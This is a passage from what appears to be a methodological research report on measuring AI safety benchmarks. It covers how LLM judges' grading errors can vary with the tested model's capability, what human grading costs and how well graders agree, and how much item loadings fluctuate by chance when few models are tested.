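Adding a human grader hardly helps unless the human's slope, meaning how much their error changes with model capability, is fixed at zero. The model judges outnumber the human, so most of their shared bias still counts as a property of the item, and the one accurate grader appears biased against strong models. A correct estimate requires assuming that some grader's error does not depend on capability. Bengs and colleagues similarly fix each student's ability at the value estimated from human scores.

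Researchers cannot test this assumption from the marks, because every choice of $k$ fits them equally well. Hiding the tested model's name from human graders makes the assumption more plausible, though strong models' harmful answers may still be harder for people to recognise. Researchers could instead write responses whose correct marks are known, some in the style of weak models and some of strong ones, and estimate the judges' slopes from those. The results would then depend on how closely the written responses resembled real ones.

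### Assumptions, parameters and too few models

If its assumptions hold, the joint model uses human labels efficiently. If half the models have a capability score of −1 and half have +1, the 1,200 randomly spread labels from the earlier calculation give an average slope in the human marks with a standard error of about 0.07. Comparing that slope with the judges' average slope on the same responses shows how biased the judges are, and the designer can then correct for that bias on every item, including those with no human label.

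This efficiency comes from assuming that a judge's capability slope is the same on every item, which there is good reason to doubt. Sachdeva and Boudol found that judges' severity varied from question to question, and a judge could easily favour strong models on misinformation items but treat all models alike on blunt requests for weapons. Each pair of item and judge could have its own slope, but with 1,000 items and six judges this would add nearly 6,000 parameters. Each item would then need enough human grades to estimate its loading, and the advantage over correcting items from a human-graded subset would largely disappear.

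The model also assumes that all graders measure the same thing. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* drops this assumption for labels of racist text. It groups annotators with similar perspectives into clusters and estimates a separate scale of racism for each cluster. If graders of safety responses differ in this way, an item may have a different loading for each group, and averaging the groups' grades would hide the disagreement, even after correcting for severity. The benchmark's designer would have to choose which group's definition of harm to use.

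Even when the assumptions are right, there are few tested models to estimate from. A benchmark of 1,000 items requires estimates of 1,000 baselines and 1,000 slopes. With 50 tested models, again at the two capability scores, the slope of an item on which 75% of responses are safe has a standard error of about 0.33, even if every response is marked correctly. More graders cannot reduce that error because they would be marking the same 50 responses.

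In simulations by Bengs and colleagues, reliable estimates of error rates that varied with ability required at least 1,000 test takers. Here the test takers are the AI models being tested, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers only 192. In the simulations with few test items, a statistical model that ignored classification errors also estimated ability with smaller average errors than the models that allowed for them.

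A designer can make the slope estimates more stable by assuming that the slopes come from a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. This helps with items whose loadings are extreme by chance, but it makes decisions about items near the cutoff depend partly on the chosen distribution. With the number of models currently tested, the data can probably support no more than one slope per judge. The designer can check whether one slope per judge is enough by leaving some human grades out of the fit and seeing whether the statistical model predicts them equally well across harm categories and for weak and strong tested models.

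## Do judges err differently on weak and strong models?

Under the attenuation formula, a judge with equal error rates for weak and strong models only shrinks existing loadings, so one well-checked judge may be enough. If a judge's error rates change with capability and other judges share that pattern, they will all produce the same false loading. There is little direct evidence on harmful responses, and most of the evidence below comes from other kinds of tasks.

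### A loading made by the judge

Suppose every tested model gives a truly harmful response to an item 30% of the time. Half the models have a capability score of −1 and half have +1, and the item's true loading is zero. The weak models' harmful replies are muddled, and the judge catches only half of them. The strong models' harmful replies are clear, and the judge catches 90%. It makes no other mistakes. It therefore marks 85% of the weak models' responses safe and 73% of the strong models', which gives a loading of

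$$r = \frac{(0.73-0.85)/2}{\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.21}} = \frac{-0.06}{0.407} \approx -0.15 .$$

The next table shows the results other graders would give for the same stored responses. The kappas are calculated assuming that, within each group of models, judges miss harmful responses independently of one another.

| Grader | Weak models marked safe | Strong models marked safe | Loading | Kappa with original judge | Kappa with accurate person |
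|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 85% | 73% | −0.15 | – | 0.77 |
| Judge with the same blind spot | 85% | 73% | −0.15 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Judge that catches 70% of harm from all models | 79% | 79% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Accurate person | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.77 | – |

All three judges catch 70% of the harm overall and have the same kappa with the human grader, so an ordinary validation report would not show how they differ. Agreement between the judges would not reveal much either, since 0.69 and 0.62 would both count as substantial. A human grader who also read muddled replies as harmless would get −0.15 too.

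A loading of −0.15 is too small for this item to be dropped under any cutoff used so far. But if a benchmark had 100 such items and the models in each group were otherwise alike, its total score would correlate with capability at about −0.83.

The size of the artefact depends on how common harm is. From the relation that Lee and colleagues use for a judged rate, an item with a harmful share $h$ in both groups has a gap in judged harm of

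$$h\,(Se_{\text{strong}} - Se_{\text{weak}}) + (1-h)\,(F_{\text{strong}} - F_{\text{weak}}),$$

where $F$ is the false-alarm rate. A 40-point gap in sensitivity moves the judged rate by 12 points when 30% of responses are harmful, but by only 1.2 points when 3% are. On that rarer kind of harm, a gap of just 2 points in the false-alarm rate would do more damage (1.9 points).

### Errors can follow capability without the judge knowing the model

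Hiding the tested model's name from the judge does not prevent this, because the judge's errors can depend on how a reply is written, and weak and strong models write differently. Suppose the judge catches every clearly written harmful reply and misses every muddled one, whichever model wrote it. If half of the weak models' harmful replies are muddled and a tenth of the strong models' are, the judge catches 50% of the weak models' harmful replies and 90% of the strong models', as in the example.

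In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) work out how this affects corrected scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Their motivating figures come from an earlier analysis of web agents, which they did not rerun. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the truly successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. All three got worse on longer runs, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed the problem. Ameur and colleagues caution that the figures don't show that length alone caused the drop.

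They also prove that asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can widen the gap between its detection rates for different kinds of harm. If a judge catches one kind of harm 40% of the time and another 90% of the time, the majority of three independent tries catches them 35% and 97% of the time, so the gap grows from 50 points to 62.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of response can remove the bias, but only where the judge's marks carry some information. In the example just given, the judge marks every muddled response safe, so people have to read those responses to find the harmful ones. The method also takes many human labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated agent runs into 48 kinds, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the runs, and 4,800 covered 80%. A random human audit of 12% of the runs gave much smaller errors than this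 method did at any label count they tried.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In an earlier example, judges missed harm in strong models' careful prose, which produced a positive loading. In Wan and colleagues' data, HarmBench's classifier missed a much larger share of harmful responses from Llama-3 than from the older Llama-2. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, were slightly less accurate on smaller models' responses.

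### What happens on questions with answer keys

The clearest evidence that judging errors vary with the capability of the graded model comes from multiple-choice questions, which have known correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions and graded them using one model's answers as the key. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

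If the judge and a tested model choose the same wrong option, the judge marks the answer right. The judge also marks a stronger model's correct answer wrong when the judge itself has the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of leading models is less independent than it might appear.

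Averaged over a benchmark, these judge errors shrink the difference between weak and strong models, but on a single item they can reverse it. Suppose 40% of weak models and 80% of strong ones answer a question correctly, which gives a true loading of 0.41. If the judge's own answer is correct, the loading is unaffected. If the judge's answer is wrong, it marks every correct answer wrong and accepts the wrong answers that match its own. If 60% of the wrong answers match, 36% of weak models and 12% of strong ones pass, and the loading becomes −0.28. A designer who saw only the benchmark average would mistake this for ordinary attenuation, even though some items' loadings are exact and others have the wrong sign.

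None of these tasks concerned harm, and a safety judge doesn't normally answer the item itself. The result applies best to items where the harm comes from a false statement. A judge that believes a medical myth could pass the weak models that repeat it and fail the strong ones that correct it. The result applies much less to a judge deciding whether a model refused to write a threatening letter.

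In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges from different developers, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake when marking two smaller models' answers to questions from the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) for each tested model, and Gemma 3's estimated lead in points.

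| Judge | Index on Gemma 3 | Index on Qwen 2.5 | Lead from raw marks | Lead with shared error rates | Lead with separate error rates | Lead from *PPI++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

Both judges marked Gemma 3's answers much less accurately, and both scored it well behind the other model even though it was the better one. Favouritism towards a judge's own family cannot explain this, because the Gemma judge also marked Gemma 3 down. Correcting both models' scores with a single pair of error rates made the comparison less accurate. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula still left Gemma 3 behind, with intervals too wide to be useful. Only *PPI++*, also with separate human-labelled samples for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimates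 of the lead were about three times too large.

If a designer had regraded these answers with the other judge, the agreement between the judges would have reassured them. But two models cannot establish a trend with capability, and Youden's index differed much less between them on mathematics questions. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in the index between tested models, with an interval. The interval must include zero for the models to share one correction, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

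### Five models grading one another

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the same prompts and grade all the answers, including their own. They used two benchmarks, MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversations scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which scores simulated mental health support from 1 to 5. They estimated each judge's bias as the difference between its score for a model and the average score the five judges gave that model.

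They found that a judge's strictness does not track its capability. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score of the five models and was the most lenient judge, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also among the strongest, were strict with every model. Strictness also changed between benchmarks, and Gemini was one of the harshest judges on MindEval.

This is mildly reassuring about severity, but a judge that is equally strict with all models hardly changes a loading. What matters is whether it is stricter with some models than with others, and here the pattern does involve capability. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 and Claude were harshest towards the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring it more than a full point below the panel average. The gap between the top-scoring model and Qwen also depended heavily on the judge:

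| Judge | MT-Bench: Gemini's score minus Qwen's | MindEval: Claude's score minus Qwen's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.72 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.69 | 3.10 |

Across these five models, MT-Bench scores would show almost no link to capability with Qwen as the judge but a strong link with Claude. Self-preference explains only part of this difference. Qwen scored Gemini 0.15 points above Llama, while GPT-5.2 put the gap at 1.30 and Claude at 1.42, and none of these three judges was grading itself. Qwen, the weak judge, most likely fails to detect real differences in quality, but there were no human scores to confirm this. Results from five judges of conversational quality are also limited evidence of how judges would grade harm.

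Zhu and colleagues propose assigning judges to prompts in rotation, so that the judges' average biases cancel while each prompt still needs only one judge. This is a sensible way to get a stable benchmark average, but it works poorly for estimating loadings, because part of the difference between two items' loadings would come from a difference between their judges.

### Would a more capable judge avoid the problem?

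The obvious remedy is to use the most capable judge available. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models are better at judging safety. They compared 13 judges with human labels on three datasets: multilingual prompts, English prompts containing recent slang or events, and a sample of responses from SORRY-Bench. They also looked at the ten general-purpose judges' scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

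No test predicted judging skill consistently across the three datasets. Instruction-following scores did not correlate significantly with judging skill on any of them. Knowledge scores correlated more strongly, averaging 0.62 on the multilingual set and 0.68 on the recent-language set. With only ten judges, however, a single correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.90. Skill on one dataset also poorly predicted skill on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges on the multilingual prompts and the best on the recent-language ones.

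Other studies have found a clearer advantage for stronger judges. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compared model sizes within two families, and the larger models did better in both, although a version of Gemma with medical training did worse than the ordinary one. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and found that the weakest of their eight judges, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. These results don't settle whether judges err differently on weak and strong models, because they all concern the capability of the judge. A judge can be skilled on average and still miss more harm in answers from weak models than in answers from strong ones, or the reverse.

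High sensitivity on both weak and strong models limits how large the problem can be. If a judge catches at least 90% of the harmful responses from each group, its sensitivity can differ by at most 10 percentage points between them. In the 30% example, with no false alarms, the false loading would then be at most about 0.03 in size. A designer needs evidence of the judge's sensitivity for each group, which a pooled figure doesn't provide.

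### Compliance or usable help

So far the example has assumed that muddled harmful replies count as harmful. Whether they do depends on the definition of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that studies of attacks on safeguards use at least three meanings of success: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or its response fulfils the harmful aim of the request.

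These definitions can give the same responses different loadings. Suppose, as before, that 30% of every model's replies try to comply, but that half of the weak models' attempts and a tenth of the strong models' are too muddled to use. Another 20% of the weak models' replies are off-topic rambling that neither refuses nor helps.

| What counts as harmful | Weak models | Strong models | True loading |
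|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit refusal | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| A substantive attempt to comply | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Usable help | 15% | 27% | −0.15 |

The original judge's loading of −0.15 was an error under the middle definition. If the attempts it missed were exactly the unusable ones, it made no mistakes under the last definition and the loading is real. In that case the label partly reflects capability, because a model can't give dangerous help unless it is able to help.

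Scoring whether a response tries to answer can give very different results from scoring whether it helps. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used eight attacks to break the refusals. Every attack got past the mathematics refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A judge scoring only compliance would have counted those attacks as successes even where the answers were useless. The drop came from the attacks rather than from differences between weak and strong models.

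If the goal is to measure whether models are willing to assist with harm, designers should label compliance, and can then treat a capability loading as a warning sign. If the goal is to measure how dangerous the responses are, they should label usable help and expect negative loadings. Dropping items because of those negative loadings would remove the ones on which stronger models are more dangerous.

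Regrading under a different rubric therefore changes the quantity measured, so a different loading isn't evidence that either judge was wrong. An unchanged loading is also ambiguous, because the judge may have ignored the new rubric. When Alloula and colleagues gave judges altered definitions of what was unsafe, the judges changed about 5% of their marks on the multilingual prompts, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions. Removing the definition altogether changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. The judges adapted more than twice as often when they were asked to sort the same prompts into "category 1" and "category 2", with no mention of safety.

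Those altered definitions changed which topics were unsafe, not whether a useless answer counts, so judges might better handle a switch from grading compliance to grading usable help. But Zhang's trivial rewordings moved harmful-response rates by up to 24 points without changing the definition. Evidently, a new rubric's wording can shift the marks even when its definition has little effect. Before comparing loadings, the designer should check a sample of the marks against human labels made under the same rubric.

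### Human labels across the capability range

To find out whether a given judge errs differently on weak and strong models on a given benchmark, the designer can draw the same number of stored responses at random from each capability band and have people grade them blind. If the average human score minus the average judge score is the same in every band, the judge's errors are not creating an average link to capability. If the difference varies, the designer can measure by how much.

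In the 30% example, people would find harm that the judge missed in 15% of the weak models' responses and 3% of the strong models'. With 300 labels in each group, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, small enough to detect the difference easily. Splitting the labels evenly matters when most of the tested models are in one group. If 40 of 50 models were strong, a simple random sample of 600 responses would contain only about 120 from weak models, and the standard error would rise to 3.4 points.

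Three or more capability bands would be better than two, because two could miss a judge that errs most on mid-capability models. Each band should also include models from several developers. Otherwise, if a judge misgrades one model family because of its writing style, the errors could look like an effect of capability, which may be all that happened in Fiedler's biology comparison.

Existing human labels don't meet these conditions. The coin-flip audit covered only four models, and Wan and colleagues covered only two. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks down its evaluator's errors by tested model, but it compares only frontier models, none of them weak.

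Graders could record both whether the model tried to comply and whether its response would help someone cause harm. The designer could then estimate the judge's errors under either definition, with graders reading each response only once. The designer could also check whether the judge's marks follow the compliance labels for strong models but the usable-help labels for weak ones.

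## What human grading of harmful responses costs, and how far graders agree

Human graders can check a judge only if their marks are reliable and the designer can afford enough grading. They agree well on ordinary responses but much less on borderline ones. Human grading is affordable for at least a subset of responses, but some responses need a specialist, and a few are too dangerous to show to anyone.

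### Agreement on ordinary and borderline responses

The most relevant figures come from studies in which people graded models' responses rather than prompts or social media posts. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) drew 600 responses at random from their experiment, and two annotators independently marked each one harmful or harmless. Their agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89.

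In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators with backgrounds in AI safety to mark 2,939 outputs from models that handle both text and images, once with the user's request and once without it. Average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.85 with the request and 0.74 without it. For edited images without the request, it fell to 0.63, because a small edit may look innocent to someone who doesn't know what the user asked for.

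Graders should therefore see the prompt as well as the response. But seeing the prompt may not explain the whole difference in agreement. Annotators who saw it could also label an output as an explicit refusal, and refusals are easy to recognise, so the 0.85 may overstate how well they agreed about harm.

Borderline responses produce much less agreement. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BABELSAFE*, a benchmark based on AI regulations in 13 language settings. They made its responses deliberately hard to grade. The unsafe ones avoid openly malicious wording, and the safe ones engage with the request before steering away from it. In each language, ten people marked 20 responses against a stated rule. Their individual marks matched the benchmark's labels 72.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for simple prompts and 81.6% across all prompts and responses.

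These percentages measure agreement between people and language models. Five models labeled the benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases where at least four agreed. When a person's label differs from the models' label, either could just as easily be wrong.

The majority of the ten marks matched the models' label on 82.7% of responses, compared with 72.6% for individual marks. If each grader had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, the majority would have matched it about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some responses are much harder than others, and that graders either split evenly on the hard ones or mostly reject the models' label. Hiring more graders would not settle the even splits, and where most graders reject the label, it would only confirm that people and models apply the rule differently.

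### Prompts and social media posts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, studied the grading of prompts. Their dataset is also called AIMS but is unrelated to the Stanford catalogue. They scored prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix with a set of classifiers and kept the uncertain cases, those with a predicted chance of harm between 35% and 65%. Six university students then marked these prompts. On the 225 prompts that more than one student marked, kappa was 0.55.

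The students' marks also differed from WildGuardMix's original labels on 27.5% of prompts. Of all prompts, 15.2% were labeled safe in the dataset but marked harmful by the students, and 12.3% were labeled harmful but marked safe. The 27.5% figure compares the students' marks with an older set of labels, so it doesn't measure how often people change their minds. It also doesn't apply to typical prompts, because Ferrao and colleagues chose difficult ones.

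Agreement was lower still in Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, in which three crowdworkers from a pool of 34 labelled each of 1,000 posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Average kappa ranged from 0.16 for satire to 0.43 for conspiracy theories. For hate speech, the label closest to a safety grade, kappa was 0.32 despite 91% raw agreement, because few posts received that label. On every label, six language models agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did, but this could reflect shared habits as easily as accuracy.

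Wang and colleagues also found that workers' politics affected their labels. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.27 between ideology and labeling a post as speculation, and 0.17 between ideology and labeling it as hate speech. Workers further to the right used the hate speech label somewhat more often. These effects are mostly small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because the roughly 3,000 assignments came from only 34 people. Only three of them were Republicans, so one worker's habits could look like a party difference.

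On a safety benchmark, differences like these would distort a capability loading if some people graded mostly weak models and others mostly strong ones. Assigning responses to graders at random can prevent this.

### Prices and a worked budget

Wang and colleagues give the most direct price comparison. They estimated that one worker, paid $15 an hour and taking 28 seconds a post, would cost about $130 for 1,000 posts. The six models cost between $0.05 and $8.97 for the same posts.

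Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, report an even larger gap in cost. They paid crowdworkers about $1,100 to write captions and explanations for 2,000 memes, or 55 cents each. Models did similar work on 9,500 memes for $3 to $30, or at most a third of a cent each. Writing an explanation takes longer than marking a response harmful, so a single mark on a short text would probably cost less than 55 cents.

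For a full benchmark, suppose three people grade every response from 60 models to 400 items, taking two minutes each time:

$$400 \times 60 \times 3 \times 2\ \text{minutes} = 144{,}000\ \text{minutes} = 2{,}400\ \text{hours}.$$

Zhao and colleagues paid their annotators $12 an hour. At that rate, the bill would be $28,800. They paid legal professionals $30 an hour to check whether the benchmark's rules were faithful to the regulations, and at that rate the bill would be $72,000. A biologist or a security researcher may charge more.

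The two minutes are an assumption, and the cost depends heavily on it:

| Time per mark | Hours | Cost at $12 an hour | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 seconds (Wang and colleagues, posts) | 560 | $6,720 | $16,800 |
| 57 seconds (Ferrao and colleagues, prompts) | 1,140 | $13,680 | $34,200 |
| 2 minutes (assumed here) | 2,400 | $28,800 | $72,000 |
| 3 minutes (Meguellati and colleagues, memes) | 3,600 | $43,200 | $108,000 |

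The 57-second median includes the time spent writing a sentence about what the user wanted. The posts averaged only 32 words, but a model's answer to a dangerous request can run to several hundred, so two minutes seems more realistic for a benchmark with long responses.

These figures leave out recruitment, training and wasted work. Meguellati and colleagues tried 300 crowdworkers and kept 70. Wang and colleagues found that workers often marked everything true or everything false until the researchers tightened the entry requirements.

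Grading a subset is far cheaper. Having three people grade each of the 3,200 responses in the earlier plan would take 320 hours and cost $3,840 at $12 an hour or $9,600 at $30. Many research groups could afford that, so cost is a poor reason to skip human grading altogether, though it does justify not grading the full table by hand. Keeping a fully graded table up to date is also manageable, since each new model would add 40 hours, or $480 at the lower rate.

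If the designer only wants the judge's average error, a budget of 1,200 marks gives a more precise estimate when spent on one mark for each of 1,200 responses than on three marks for each of 400. Some responses still need more than one mark so that the designer can measure how far the graders agree.

### When grading needs a specialist

Whether a grader needs expertise depends on what counts as harm. Most people can see that a model has tried to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the explanation would work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives subject-matter expertise as one reason why people remain essential to red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour.

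Items that need specialist graders can take up most of the grading budget. Suppose 50 of the 400 items need specialists, with three specialists each spending ten minutes on every response. Grading these items would take 1,500 hours and cost $45,000 at $30 an hour. The other 350 items would cost $25,200 at the ordinary rate, so one-eighth of the items would account for nearly two-thirds of the total cost.

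The designer could save most of this cost by having ordinary graders first pick out the responses that try to comply. A plain refusal can't be usable help, so no chemist needs to read it. If a fifth of the responses try to comply, the specialists' work drops to 300 hours and $9,000. However, an ordinary grader might overlook an attempt written in technical language, and the specialist would never see it.

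It is unclear how often the specialists would agree. The kappas above come mostly from students, crowdworkers and people with backgrounds in AI safety, so they are a poor guide to how biologists, chemists or security researchers would grade. Two chemists might accept every fact in a response and still disagree about how much it would help a novice. A pilot in which two specialists grade the same 100 responses could show how often they agree. It would take about 33 hours and cost $1,000 at the same rate.

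### The effect on the people who grade

Reading harmful text for hours can also hurt the reader. The best evidence concerns red teamers, whose work often includes labelling harmful outputs. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study, red teamers consistently said their organisations failed to acknowledge the psychological toll of this work. The toll was especially heavy for those who dealt with images and video. One participant called repetitive labelling mentally exhausting and compared it to spending an hour or two in a psychological experiment.

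*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that organisations have an ethical duty to make sure red teamers can work without lasting psychological harm. Such accounts and arguments can't establish how common this harm is. Red teamers also think up harmful requests and draw out the responses, whereas graders only read the results, so their risks may differ.

The full budget of 2,400 hours equals 60 weeks of full-time reading for one person. If the designer limited each grader to two hours a day, one person would need 1,200 working days, so in practice the designer would need more graders. Each one needs training and brings their own idea of what counts as harm. The 320 hours for the subset would expose people to much less harmful material, which is a reason to prefer it even if the designer has plenty of money.

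Graders also need a way to decline. Ferrao and colleagues let annotators flag any prompt they did not want to label, but the same flag also covered prompts that were nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous. The researchers removed 222 of 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mostly because of these flags. It is unclear how many flags came from discomfort. If graders tend to skip the most disturbing responses, the remaining grades cover a milder set than the designer sampled.

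### What people's errors do to a loading

Human errors weaken a loading in the same way as a judge's random errors. Suppose that two graders have the same error rates, and that their errors are unrelated to each other and to the tested model's capability. If $\kappa_j$ is their kappa on item $j$, the loading from one person's marks is, on average,

$$r^{\text{human}}_j = \sqrt{\kappa_j}\; r^{\text{true}}_j .$$

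When $k$ people mark each response and the designer uses the share who marked it safe, test theory's Spearman–Brown formula gives the value that replaces $\kappa_j$:

$$\frac{k\,\kappa_j}{1+(k-1)\,\kappa_j}.$$

The next table applies both formulas to an item with a true loading of 0.35.

| Kappa between graders | Loading from one grader | Loading from the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (Peng and colleagues, with the request) | 0.32 | 0.34 |
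| 0.74 (Peng and colleagues, without the request) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 (Ferrao and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.32 (Wang and colleagues, hate speech) | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The table is only a guide to the size of the effect, because these kappas pool many texts and the formula needs the kappa within one item. It does show that the items people find hardest to grade lose the most. With one grader and a screening cutoff of 0.30, the designer would drop an item with a kappa of 0.85 and keep one with a kappa of 0.55, although both follow capability equally closely.

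Correcting a good judge with such marks can even make it look worse. With a perfect judge, the item's loading would be its true value of 0.35. If people grade every response to the item with a kappa of 0.55, adding the human-minus-judge difference changes the loading to the human value of 0.26. This happens because the correction treats every disagreement as the judge's error, even though the graders made all the errors in this example.

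Dividing the human loading by $\sqrt{\kappa_j}$ would undo the weakening on average, but it requires a good estimate of each item's kappa, and kappa is unstable on lopsided items. Graders can also share a misreading, for instance when they all mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one. This raises kappa without making the marks more accurate, so the formula corrects too little. Averaging three marks is safer than relying on the formula, but it doesn't remove a shared misreading either.

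### Responses that nobody grades

Some material never reaches human graders. Chu and colleagues left child sexual abuse material out of their dataset so that nobody could misuse it, and many countries criminalize possessing it. A developer may also restrict who can read a response that might help someone build a weapon. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything on which fewer than four of the five models agreed, which made their labels cleaner but also removed the disputed cases, where human grades might have been most informative.

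If designers withhold whole items from human graders, no human checks the judge's grades on those items, and the remaining items are a poor substitute. The withheld items may well have unusually strong links to capability, as the hazardous biology test did in Ren and colleagues' results. A judge could also grade fraud and harassment items accurately but misgrade pathogen questions, and a human-graded subset without those questions would not reveal those errors.

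Withholding individual responses can directly distort an item's loading. Suppose 30 weak models, each with a capability score of −1, and 30 strong models, each with a score of +1, answer an item. Six of the weak models' responses and 15 of the strong models' responses are harmful. The designer withholds the ten most dangerous responses, all from strong models.

| | Weak models marked safe | Strong models marked safe | Loading |
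|---|---|---|---|
| People grade all 60 responses | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 | −0.31 |
| People grade the 50 that remain | 24 of 30 | 15 of 20 | −0.06 |

The designer drops the item because its loading, computed from all the responses, exceeds the 0.30 cutoff in absolute value. Excluding the ten withheld responses makes the item appear almost unrelated to capability.

The designer could count the withheld responses as harmful, which would be right in this example. But if a judge picked them out, the designer would be relying on the judge's marks for the very responses that determine the result. A more cautious approach is to compute the loading twice, once with all ten counted as harmful and once with all ten counted as safe. Here the two loadings are −0.31 and 0.04, so the designer cannot tell from the human marks alone whether to drop the item.

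## How to tell a change of judge from chance when few models are tested

An item's capability loading is a correlation across models, and most safety benchmarks have results from only a few dozen models. A loading can therefore fall on the wrong side of the screening cutoff by chance. If it crosses back after regrading, the designer may blame the first judge for an error caused by an unrepresentative set of models. To tell these two causes apart, the designer needs to know how much loadings vary when the judge stays the same.

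### Why dropped items look better the second time

Suppose a designer tests 60 models on 400 items that have no true link to capability, and drops every item with a loading larger than 0.25 in size. Each loading has a standard error of about 0.13, so the designer would drop about 5% of the items, or 20 of them, by mistake. A cutoff of 0.30 would still drop about eight.

In a real benchmark some loadings are genuine, but chance will have exaggerated many of those that cross the cutoff. Suppose the true loadings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. An item with a measured loading of 0.40 then has an expected true loading of about 0.23. If the designer tested 60 new models with the same judge, its loading would probably fall below 0.30.

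Regrading the stored responses should produce a smaller drop, because only the judge's errors are new. If two equally accurate judges disagree at random on 10% of responses, and three-quarters of the responses are safe, we should expect a loading of 0.40 under the first judge to fall to about 0.35 under the second by chance alone. A drop to 0.10 probably has some other cause.

This effect can mislead a designer who regrades only the dropped items. The loadings of those items will shrink on average, as if the first judge had inflated them. But if the judges are equally accurate, the average size of the loadings over all the items shouldn't change, so the loadings of the kept items will rise slightly to offset the fall. The designer should also regrade a random sample of kept items to check for this rise.

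### How far item estimates move under one judge

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives the best figures on how much an item's discrimination can shift by chance. The researchers collected one response per item from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and scored each benchmark with the judge its designers prescribed. They then split the models randomly into two halves and estimated every item's discrimination separately in each half. Although the judge was the same for both halves, the 25 most discriminating items in the first half kept, on average, only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench (a set of harmful requests) and 38% on HarmBench.

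Part of this loss comes from items that happen to separate the models in one half perfectly and so have no finite slope without a prior. When the researchers added priors, a form of regularization, retention rose to 68% and 76%. The priors contain no new information about any particular item, so they probably help mainly by shrinking the inflated estimates in the first half, which leaves less to lose in the second. Even with priors, the top items lost about a quarter to a third of their discrimination just because the models were different.

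Those figures measure how well items discriminate on each benchmark's own trait, not how strongly they are linked to an outside capability score. Loadings measured as correlations should hold up better than 28%, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. But in both cases, picking the largest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the true values.

Item parameters also depend on which models were tested. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which used 29 to 82 models per benchmark, warns that its item parameters are specific to those models, not intrinsic to the items. On one of its benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. A typical item there has only a few harmful responses, and its loading depends on which models happened to give them.

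Decisions about items can be just as sensitive. The audit in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* used six models to decide which items needed review. With only three of the six, always including the two at the ends of the range, 65.6% to 94.8% of the decisions stayed the same, depending on the benchmark and the models chosen. Cutting the number of responses per model from 20 to 15 changed fewer decisions, leaving 89.8% to 98.3% the same.

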